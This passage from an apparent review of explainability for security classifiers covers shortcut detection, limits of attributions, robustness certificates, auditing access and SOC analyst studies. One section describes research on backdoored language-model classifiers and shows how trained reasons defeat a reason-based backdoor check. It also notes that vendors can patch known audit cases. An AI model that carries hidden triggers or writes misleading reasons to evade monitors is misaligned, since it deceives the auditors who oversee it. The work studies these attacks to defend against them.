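In most of these cases the researchers were experts who were looking for faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to pictures that the classifier had not assigned to that class and counted how often its answer changed:

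S = P( f(x with signal) = c | f(x) ≠ c )

where c is the class that had the signal in training. They treated a classifier as faulty if S was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal.

Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined pictures that contained it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and the correct answer ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The maps were much less useful for the blurred background. Maps of a sound classifier, which did not use the tag, also resembled the map expected from a faulty one, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it.

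The researchers also compared maps from faulty and sound classifiers on pictures without the tag, since an unsuspecting auditor might look only at such pictures. For three of the four methods the similarity was below 0.4, which the researchers describe as weak, so the shortcut did leave some trace in the maps. But an auditor normally has no sound copy of the classifier and would not know that the map should look different. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that earlier evaluations have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. They also call for new techniques to use this information, which suggests that reading the explanations is not enough.

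In the second part of the study, 200 people judged whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad, some saw which visual concepts the classifier responded to, some saw the training pictures that had influenced it most, and a control group saw only its predictions. The table gives the median ratings of the faulty classifiers:

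| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Visual concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the faulty classifiers, but those who were not told about possible shortcuts ended up undecided. Among those who were told, only the group that saw visual concepts rejected them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for finding an unknown shortcut. They tested only image classifiers, so the results could differ for security data. A named feature such as "build tool" may be easier to notice than a blurred background, although the reader still has to know that the build tool is irrelevant. A shortcut spread over nine network features could be harder to notice.

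Explanations that reveal no shortcuts do not show that a classifier has none. For example, a classifier might rely on a marker left by a build tool. If an auditor used integrated gradients to explain ten thousand files without the marker, and the baseline also lacked it, the marker would receive no attribution in any of them.

An auditor can also use the check that Adebayo and colleagues ran on their own classifiers, which needs only black-box access. The auditor adds the suspected shortcut to inputs classified as benign and counts the new alerts. When the marker is switched on in the three-feature example, the detector flags every previously unmarked file with a raw score between −3 and 0, including the typical benign file. The altered inputs have to be realistic, and if several features carry the same trace, the auditor has to change them together.

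This check requires the auditor to already suspect a particular shortcut. When the explanations show nothing suspicious, testing the classifier on data from another source is the better check, because it can reveal a problem nobody suspected. If performance drops, something the classifier learned does not carry over to the new data, and the auditor can look for the cause by comparing explanations of its new mistakes with those of its earlier correct decisions. If performance holds up, the classifier may still be relying on a shortcut that is present in both datasets. Two malware collections would share such a shortcut if both took their benign programs from the same app store.

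## What can an auditor infer from an explanation, and does it matter who computed it?

An explanation describes how a classifier treats one input, but most audit findings are about inputs that nobody has explained. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) work out when an auditor can use explanations of some inputs to draw conclusions about others. This depends on what the auditor already knows about the classifier.

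They write this knowledge as a set F of functions that the classifier could be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Once the classifier f has scored an input x₀, only the functions that give the same score remain possible:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

An explanation E(f, x₀) then rules out every function that would have received a different explanation:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

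Ruling out a few functions is not enough, because the remaining ones may still allow any behaviour on real data. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample S of other inputs,

P( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

where "F_explain on S" means all the lists of predictions that functions in F_explain can produce for S. In words, the explanation must sometimes narrow down what the classifier could predict elsewhere, beyond what its score for x₀ already reveals.

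An explanation that only repeated the score would be perfectly faithful but add no information. At the other extreme, a single explanation of the three-feature detector can let an auditor predict the score of every other file. Suppose the auditor knows that the detector's raw score is linear and receives File A's score of 3.4 with the gradient (6, 2, 3). The gradient gives the weights, and subtracting each feature's contribution from the score gives the constant, 3.4 − 5.4 − 1.0 − 3.0 = −6.

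Most detectors are far more complicated. Günther and colleagues prove the following results for features that vary continuously:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the classifier could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slope | slope and curvature are both limited: ‖∇f(x)‖ < α and ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖ |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has at most K levels |
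| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has at most K levels, or the slope is limited and the counterfactual's score is known |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | – | the classifier belongs to any of these classes |

The closest counterfactual is an exception because every input nearer to the original gets the original decision. Search software rarely guarantees that the counterfactual it finds is the closest, so most counterfactuals belong in the third row.

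Under the definition, an explanation is informative if it provides any information, however little. For trees with K levels, the proof relies on a sample of about 2^K inputs, which is 8 for three levels and more than a million for 20. An explanation of a deep tree can therefore be informative in theory but of little use to an auditor.

### Two detectors with the same score and slope

If File A's imports and build-tool marker stay fixed, the small detector's raw score depends only on entropy: z₁ = 6e − 2. Now imagine a second detector with the score

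z₂ = 3.4 + 0.01 · sin(600(e − 0.9))

At File A's entropy of 0.9, both scores are 3.4 and both gradients are 6. The scores differ at every other entropy. The first detector drops the alert when entropy falls below 0.333, but the second never drops it, because its score stays between 3.39 and 3.41. An auditor who has only File A's score and gradient cannot tell which detector produced them.

The second detector is unusual because its slope swings from 6 to −6 within about 0.005 units of entropy. A limit on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, rules it out, but a limit on slope would not, because its slope is never steeper than 6.

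The general proof works the same way. Suppose g is any function that gives x₀ the same score as the real classifier f, and consider any finite sample of other inputs. Because the sample is finite, some small region around x₀ contains none of it. We can replace g with f near x₀ and join the two smoothly within that region. The patched function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's predictions on the whole sample, so the gradient rules out none of those predictions. The same patching works around several points at once. If the classifier could be any differentiable function, then no finite number of gradients rules out any predictions on a finite sample of other inputs.

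With a curvature limit β, the score at another input x must lie within

f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀) ± (β/2)‖x − x₀‖²

Suppose β is 10 and File A's entropy falls by r. The score is then within 5r² of 3.4 − 6r. The alert is certain to survive any drop of up to 0.42, but the auditor can't be sure that a larger drop would cancel it, because the upper limit on the score never falls below 1.6. To prove from the gradient that lowering entropy could cancel the alert, the auditor would need to know that β is below about 4.9.

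These proofs do not cover detectors whose features are all yes-or-no, such as the PDF classifier that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt, because there are no inputs between neighbouring ones where the function could be altered. A counterfactual for such a detector is informative if real files can have exactly those feature values, but it may show the decision only for that one combination.

### How large a change must be to flip a decision

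A limit on slope is useful even without an explanation. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If an input's score is d above the threshold, the score has to fall by at least d to cancel the alert, so no change to the input smaller than d/L can cancel it. For File A, d is 3.4. With Euclidean distance, L is √(6² + 2² + 3²) = 7, which gives a safe radius of about 0.49.

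*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for classifiers with several outputs, where d is the gap between the two highest scores. The Euclidean radius for a network with separate "malicious" and "benign" outputs is this gap divided by (√2 · L), according to the formula in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025).

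*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have a known L, calls such a radius a certificate. The classifier returns it along with the decision, whereas verification requires a separate algorithm to test a given radius. The certificate is exact for a linear detector, but for a deep network engineers can often prove only a loose upper limit on L. If they could show only that L is at most 70, File A's certificate would shrink to 0.05 even though the detector had not changed. A small certificate is therefore weak evidence that a decision is fragile.

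An auditor should also ask which real changes fall within the radius. Switching File A's build-tool marker is a change of 1, so the certificate does not cover it. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a malicious-prompt detector against small changes to word embeddings. Replacing one word with another may move an embedding much further than that. If so, the certificate covers no edit an attacker could make.

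*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a limit that suits security data better. Its stability property puts a cap c on how much the score can change when one feature takes any other value, and is intended for features that attackers can change cheaply. In the small detector, c is 3 for the marker and 2 for suspicious imports. File A scores 3.4, so changing either one alone cannot cancel the alert. The typical benign file is 2.2 below the threshold, so changing the marker could trigger a false alarm, and it does.

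Because the property holds for every possible input, it still holds when software and attacks change. To train a detector with this property, Chen and colleagues use a program to search for inputs that violate it, then retrain the detector and repeat until the program can prove that none exist. A Twitter spam-account detector with five such properties had a 5.4% lower detection rate and a 0.1% higher false-positive rate than an ordinary tree ensemble. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) reports that experiments could not confirm stability for any model not deliberately trained to have it. An auditor should therefore not expect an existing detector to have such a guarantee.

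### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

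The problem arises even with a single feature. If only entropy varies, its integrated-gradients attribution is the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. For z₁ and a baseline of zero, that is 3.4 − (−2) = 5.4. A third detector might rise from −2 to 5 at an entropy of 0.7, then fall back to 3.4 at 0.9. Its attribution is also 5.4, but slightly lowering File A's entropy would raise its score instead of lowering it. The attribution correctly gives the total change in score from the baseline, but it doesn't show whether a small increase in entropy at the input would raise or lower the score.

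The theorem extends this to many features. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Suppose an auditor uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise the score. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model whose score falls, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one whose score rises. Then

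specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The plain gradient does not have this problem for small enough changes, since it does not depend on a distant baseline.

The worst case might never occur in trained models, which are not arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. None of the datasets came from security, and the tabular networks were small.

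These results seem to conflict with those of Warnecke and colleagues, who found integrated gradients among the best methods for security detectors, because the two studies tested different kinds of change. Warnecke and colleagues mostly set the top features to zero, a large change towards a common baseline, which is the kind integrated gradients describe. Bilodeau and colleagues made small changes near the input. An auditor could therefore use integrated gradients to support a statement about the difference between a file and its baseline, but should not use them to advise a programmer to reduce entropy slightly.

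*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed in such cases. This is another reason to treat related measurements as a group.

The surest way to learn how a classifier responds to a change is to make the change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the slope is at most L. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the score by at least ε. With n random trials, the chance of noticing is

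1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and there are no false findings, because the auditor reports only changes that actually occurred. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92% chance. For ten features that may change together, the figure rises to about 20,000 trials. That is feasible for one suspected shortcut, but not for every combination of 2,568 features. Without a limit on slope, no finite number of trials is enough.

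Günther and colleagues accept that explanations still work as a heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Their definition also covers only what an auditor can rule out with certainty, and they leave probabilistic arguments to future work. An engineer who sees a build-tool marker at the top of a list has a good reason to switch it off and rerun the detector, since a false lead wastes one query. An auditor can use explanations in the same way, provided the signed finding rests on the follow-up test.

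### Checking explanations that someone else computed

An auditor may receive only a file of past decisions, each with the vendor's explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many such records it takes to check whether the explanations fit the classifier.

They treat an explanation of input x as a simple rule g_x together with a region R_x around x in which the rule is supposed to hold. The rule's error is the share of real inputs in the region for which it gives the wrong decision:

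error(x) = P( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x )

To estimate how many explanations have an error above some tolerance, an auditor needs other records that fall inside the regions where those explanations apply. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all inputs, the number of records needed grows roughly as 1/λ. For example, if a region contains one file in a million, a sample of a million files would include on average one that could test the explanation for that region.

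Regions can be much smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset on three nested spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. If a linear rule for a point on the outer sphere is wrong for less than a sixth of its region, that region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That is about one input in 20,000 with 10 features, and about one in 450 quadrillion with 38.

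Real security data are less extreme, because an auditor can test the same explanation on many near-identical flows from one attack campaign. But unusual alerts, which are often the ones in dispute, have few such neighbours. The result also does not apply to SHAP, which does not specify a region where its attributions should hold.

In this setting the auditor cannot choose the inputs. An auditor with query access could create neighbours of a disputed file and compare the classifier's decisions on them with the vendor's rule. This solves the shortage of records, but the auditor has to check that the new inputs could exist. Even if the rule matched every decision, the explanation could still mislead in other ways, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard such a match as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

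### Queries, parameters and training data

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more access than this. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. A vendor who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

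They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs this access most, because they cannot tell from the parameters that all the malicious files came from one collection.

| Who computes the explanation | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Whether the explanations fit the decisions that the auditor has seen | Whether they describe the deployed model, and how it treats other inputs |
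| An auditor with queries | Whether a particular change alters a decision, and how much shuffling a feature raises the error | Behaviour on inputs not yet tried, unless the slope has a known limit |
| An auditor with the parameters | Exact gradients, a limit on L, and whether a feature enters the calculation at all | Whether the live service uses these parameters, and where the training data came from |

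An honest vendor's explanation is subject to the same mathematical limits as the auditor's own. Günther and colleagues stress that their negative results hold even when the provider has the best intentions. Access to the model changes how much the auditor knows before seeing an explanation. An auditor with the parameters knows exactly which function the classifier computes, so an explanation can add no information under Günther and colleagues' definition. That definition covers what an auditor could deduce in principle, regardless of the effort required. An explanation can still be valuable in practice because nobody can read millions of parameters.

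A vendor who controls both the model and the explanation software can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Several precautions protect an audit:

- The auditor chooses the test inputs and does not show them to the vendor until the model is final.
- The auditor computes the explanations independently and sets the baseline and other options.
- If the vendor supplies a copy of the model, the auditor runs the same inputs through the copy and the live service and compares the scores.
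- The auditor confirms each important finding by changing an input and rerunning the live classifier.
- The audit report specifies what access the auditor had. Casper and colleagues consider this necessary for interpreting any audit result.

Vendors may refuse to share a classifier's parameters because they are trade secrets, and attackers could study a leaked copy undisturbed. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. The vendor can offer an interface that lets auditors run their own calculations on the model but not copy it. Auditors can develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. They can also work at the vendor's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under the confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules that apply to financial auditors. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem. For a small malware detector,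 on-site access is probably simpler.

### When the classifier writes its own reasons

A language model used as a classifier can give a written reason with each label. Casper and colleagues note that these reasons tend not to match the model's actual reasoning. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) tested whether the reasons can still serve as a warning that someone has tampered with the model.

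The researchers planted backdoors in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, so that each model returned a label of the attacker's choice whenever a secret trigger appeared in the text. They used four kinds of trigger and five tasks. Two tasks used film reviews, and the others covered question types, toxic comments and news topics (AG News). Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time.

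The check asks for a label and a short reason, then measures how well the reason matches the input:

D(x) = 1 − max(W, C)

W is the share of meaningful words in the reason that also appear in the input. C is the greatest similarity between the reason and any single clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more. A high D means the reason has little to do with the input. For each label, the auditor sets the threshold from 256 clean examples so that the check flags about 5% of them. The auditor does not need the parameters or knowledge of the trigger.

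The table shows how well the check separated clean inputs from triggered ones. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the attacker trained | Task and model | Clean inputs the check may flag | AUC | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Four other tasks, both models | 5% | 0.983–1.000 | 0–1.9% |
| Label only | AG News, Mistral | 5% | 0.993–0.996 | 1.0% |
| Label only | AG News, Qwen | 5% | 0.749–0.994 | 1.2–50.3% |
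| Label and reason | AG News, Qwen | 10% | 0.365–0.565 | 69–92% |
| Label and reason, with a fuller check | AG News, Qwen | 10% | 0.630–0.670 | 46–63% |

The check worked very well when the attackers trained only the label, except with one kind of trigger on Qwen's news classifier. That kind of trigger was easy to detect on Mistral, so Liu and Zou attribute the failure to how Qwen writes its reasons.

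The check failed when the attackers also trained the model to give reasons that matched the text. For three of the four triggers the AUC fell below 0.5, so the reasons for triggered inputs typically looked better grounded than those for clean ones. The fuller check asks the model for exact quotations, then has it classify the quotations alone, the text without them, and separate parts of the text. It counts towards an alarm if a quotation or part gets a different label from the full text, or if the label stays the same when the quotations are removed. This helped, but about half of the attacks still got through, partly because the compromised model was checking itself. A genuine quotation can also contain the attacker's own sentence.

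Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". Their checks give a strong signal of whether the reason matches the input and a partial signal of whether the quoted text supports the label, but they do not settle whether that text caused the decision.

Even the successful results suit human review better than automatic blocking. The check flagged up to 3.7% of clean inputs in practice. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger and the check flagged 3% of the rest, only about one flag in 300 would point to a trigger. An auditor could use a high D to choose which decisions to examine, but a low D does not show that the model is sound or that its stated reason is the true one.

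### Who should see an explanation

Releasing an explanation reveals information about the model and sometimes about its data. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of this problem and find that no kind of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They recommend choosing a defence based on what needs protecting and how an outsider might obtain the explanation.

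An auditor should see full explanations, including raw scores and settings, under a duty of confidentiality. Analysts need the explanations for the alerts they handle, but rarely need to run unlimited explanations on files they choose. A programmer whose software the scanner has quarantined needs enough information to contest the decision, which might be a general reason and a way to request a human review. If that reason leaves out details that could help an attacker, the programmer cannot check it against the full explanation, so the auditor should check a sample of such notices. Where the full explanation points to a shortcut, the vendor should fix the classifier instead of advising programmers to avoid the feature.

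The operator should restrict access to stored explanations at least as strictly as access to the inputs they describe. A highlighted prompt or a quoted reason may reproduce part of a private email, and a report made for one person can later leak to others.

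## Do explanations help analysts make better decisions and trust the classifier appropriately?

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still not help the analyst. The analyst might like the explanation, say it increases their trust, use it during real work, or decide more accurately because of it. Studies often merge these four outcomes, although each can occur without the others. For example, analysts can praise a chart they never open at work, or their trust can rise while their decisions stay the same.

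Overall accuracy can also hide what happens when the classifier is wrong. Suppose each alert is either real or false, the classifier's verdict is right on a share q of them, and the analyst accepts a share a of the right verdicts and a share b of the wrong ones. The analyst's accuracy is then

q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 cases right. Without explanations, an analyst might accept 80 of the right verdicts and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, which makes 86 correct decisions. With explanations, the analyst might accept 88 of the right verdicts and 8 of the wrong ones, which makes 90. Accuracy has improved, but the analyst now catches only two of the classifier's mistakes instead of six, and would have done just as well by accepting every verdict unread. Appropriate trust means accepting most right verdicts and few wrong ones, so a study has to report both acceptance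 rates.

### A tool that analysts rarely opened

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested explanations on live alerts in a SOC. They followed a team of 11 analysts who took turns handling incidents. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the analysts decided whether to promote an alert to an "event" for deeper investigation. A new tool showed them the ten features that contributed most to the classifier's label according to TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees.

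Software logged the analysts' actions for 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days after. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them. An older explanation display already existed, so the study compares two explanation displays and has no period without explanations.

| | Before the new tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 (22%) | 2 (25%) |
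| Average time those two events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |
| Analysts agreed with a definite classifier verdict | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |

The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a 16-question survey on trust and satisfaction, but only one replied. The study therefore provides data on use but almost none on satisfaction or self-reported trust.

These numbers are too small for most conclusions. A standard 95% confidence interval for two events out of eight is about 3% to 65%. The researchers would have needed nearly 70 events in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the opening rate from 22% to 44%, and collecting that many would have taken this team nine months to a year per period. We can't conclude anything from the difference in time, because one of the two later events stayed open for a day.

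The study also cannot settle whether explanations affect accuracy. According to its abstract, explanations did not improve accuracy, but the log records how the analysts' conclusions compared with the classifier's verdicts, not with the truth. The analysis also covers only the 17 promoted events, so it leaves out the other 2,817 alerts, which would include any attack that an analyst wrongly dismissed.

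The deployment does show that a working team can leave an explanation tool almost unused. This was partly because the classifier's verdict appeared in the analysts' main dashboard, while the explanation was behind a collapsed menu in a separate program. Some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the one-day training. A better position might have helped, but Nyre-Yu and colleagues came to doubt that explaining the classifier's verdicts would help these analysts decide. The analysts had several detectors that often contradicted one another, and they could inspect the suspicious file directly, so working out why one detector had reached its verdict was not the quickest way to a decision.

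### The people who maintain the model

The researchers then interviewed the three people who maintained the classifier. Maintainers look for wrong verdicts and unusual cases, check whether each file is really malicious, and decide whether to add it to the training data. They therefore have more reason than an analyst to ask why the model reached a particular verdict.

All three said that the tool lacked a confidence figure. The interviews also included a request for the total evidence on each side, because the tool displayed only ten of the model's hundreds of features. Omitting these totals can mislead analysts, as in Fomin's prompt classifier, where ten large contributions hid almost as much evidence against the verdict. Feature names were another obstacle. An analyst may not know what "pdf text keyword view" means, and the tool did not show which part of the PDF had triggered it.

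In the interviews, the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, but Nyre-Yu and colleagues had found that analysts tended to agree with the model. If a maintainer treats that agreement as independent confirmation, the model's mistakes could end up as labels in its training data. Three interviews at one organisation can't show how common this is, but an auditor can check for it by asking whether the people who label the training data see the model's classification first.

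### What practitioners ask for

Interviews show more easily which explanations people want than which ones help them. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, including seven managers and only two analysts by job title. The researchers described four kinds of explanation, with examples adapted to each person's work: the most influential features, the classifier's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address in question. Between 14 and 16 people thought each kind would help. Most were imagining how they would use the explanations, since only three had ever seen highlighted features in a security tool and seven had seen a confidence score.

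Ten of the 18 practitioners wanted explanations to check the model and nine wanted them to understand the security event, so the study doesn't show that practitioners care more about the incident than about the model. Highlighted features and confidence were the most popular choices for checking the model, but nobody mentioned confidence as a way to understand an event. For that, people wanted to know how the alert related to earlier ones, who might be attacking and what to do next.

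They disagreed about confidence scores. One manager would have staff investigate anything below 70% by hand, while a researcher said that a figure such as 72% makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer. Some also worried about wrong explanations, and a security engineer described how a wrong explanation might lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive.

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed explanations to ten people who worked in or supported a single SOC in Norway. The interviewees compared two prepared alerts about network scanning. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when a machine sends more than 50 connection requests in a second, and the other came from a neural network. The researchers presented the neural network's alert without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. The interviewees thought neither alert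 would be faster to analyse, but that the neural network's alert demanded more skill. Many wanted more information about the model than LIME and SHAP provided. This surprised the researchers, who had planned to hide such details from analysts.

One interviewee praised SHAP and LIME for pointing out features the interviewee would never have thought to check. But the SHAP table listed a time-to-live of 254 as its second feature and a TCP window size as its third, and the paper records no objection to either. The neural network was trained on UNSW-NB15, the dataset in which Sarhan and colleagues had identified time-to-live as a probable shortcut. Atif and Ali later removed window sizes as well before their classifier worked on another computer network. The SHAP list may have described the neural network accurately, but at least one interviewee took it as useful knowledge about attacks.

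Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, drew on a much larger group. They surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 working analysts, using sample dashboards and written explanations instead of live alerts. Many SOCs divide analysts into three tiers, and the interviewees' preferences differed accordingly:

| Tier | Main work | Interviewees | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
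| 1 | Sorting incoming alerts | 9 | A short summary, known signs of compromise and the next step |
| 2 | Investigating incidents | 11 | An account that links related alerts |
| 3 | Hunting for hidden threats | 4 | Model internals and uncertainty |

These findings fit the earlier studies well. Interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts while sorting alerts, and the Sandia team rarely used them either. Interviewees also wanted context, as analysts had before, so this wish is unlikely to be specific to Mink and colleagues' sample. But the tier 3 preferences come from only four people, and all of these findings concern what analysts say they want.

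Rastogi and colleagues also present a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls with too much. They made it by coding interview statements for trust and complexity and averaging the results, so it summarises opinions. They did not vary the amount of detail and measure how trust changed.

In a small simulation, analysts sorted ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. The adapted explanations cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and mental workload by 18%. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64% with basic explanations. The paper does not report the number of participants. Matching the model's confidence is also a poor measure of appropriate trust, because someone who fully trusts a confident but wrong model would score well.

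The paper also reports that participants would accept explanations with lower predictive accuracy if they seemed relevant and were supported by evidence. One analyst reasoned that information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in 60% of cases. That reasoning leaves out the other 40%, where the analyst would have to notice the error.

### Two experiments that measured accuracy

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which groups of features to examine for each alert. Their 13 participants were not analysts, and only one had used an intrusion detection system. Each classified 12 alerts from public datasets, four in each of three conditions: seeing all the features, seeing only the suggested ones, and being able to switch between the two. SHAP charts showed the evidence for and against each type of attack but did not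 recommend an answer.

The researchers chose four alerts for each condition: one attack that a classifier had caught, one benign flow it had passed, one false alarm and one missed attack. The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly.

| | All features | Suggested features only | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Caught attack | 84.6% | 100% | 100% |
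| Benign flow | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| False alarm | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Missed attack | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

When shown only the suggested features, participants were faster and got 45 of 52 alerts right instead of 34. Their reported trust in the explanations fell slightly, so judging the displays by trust alone would have favoured the worse one.

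Participants had SHAP explanations in all three conditions, so the experiment tests whether a shorter selection of features helps, not whether explanations help. When they had all the features, every participant got the false alarm wrong, but there was no group without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation contributed to the mistake.

The improvement on false alarms, which accounts for 7 of the 11 additional correct answers, is also less clear than it looks. Working alone from its suggested features, ContextBuddy was right on one of the study's three false alarms and all three missed attacks. The shorter display may have helped partly because the evidence behind it pointed to the right answer more often. Each participant in this condition judged one of two possible false alarms. If ContextBuddy was right about one of the two, participants who simply followed it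 would have been correct about half the time, close to the 53.8% observed. But they didn't always follow it, since everyone who used the assistant recognised the benign flows and ContextBuddy alone got one of those wrong.

Participants always completed the free-switching condition last, so fatigue may explain some of its poor results. Singh and colleagues plan to repeat the work with professional analysts.

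*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) included 12 working analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Rajhans is an engineering manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. One of the four styles, a hybrid, showed the confidence score first and a written reason on request. Two senior analysts had set the correct answers.

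| | Confidence score | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

In a typical counterfactual, participants read that the system would have given the alert a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. They could use sliders to try other values. Participants made significantly better decisions with counterfactuals than with a confidence score or a written reason alone, but counterfactuals took the longest and required the most effort. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the counterfactual and hybrid styles.

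The result is promising for counterfactuals, but it comes from only 96 decisions per style. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can rank the four styles but can't show that any of them is better than the verdict alone. The recommendations also came from a fixed template built on a GPT language model instead of a trained security classifier. Participants may therefore never have had to deal with several correct counterfactuals at once or with ones that describe impossible inputs, which are the main difficulties with real counterfactuals.

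Rajhans's "trust calibration" score is a questionnaire score on which a higher number means more trust, so a participant who trusted every wrong recommendation could get 100. Rajhans does not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, which would have been a better test of calibration. The study also describes the hybrid's changes of judgement as justified, although its definition counts any change after reading the explanation, including from right to wrong. Rajhans noticed that some novices accepted the written reasons uncritically.

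### Confidence and the cost of a mistake

A feature list doesn't tell an analyst how likely an alert has to be before it deserves investigation. That depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose an alert has a probability p of being an attack. Closing it costs p · C_FN on average, where C_FN is the cost of a missed attack, and escalating it costs (1 − p) · C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is cheaper when

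p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

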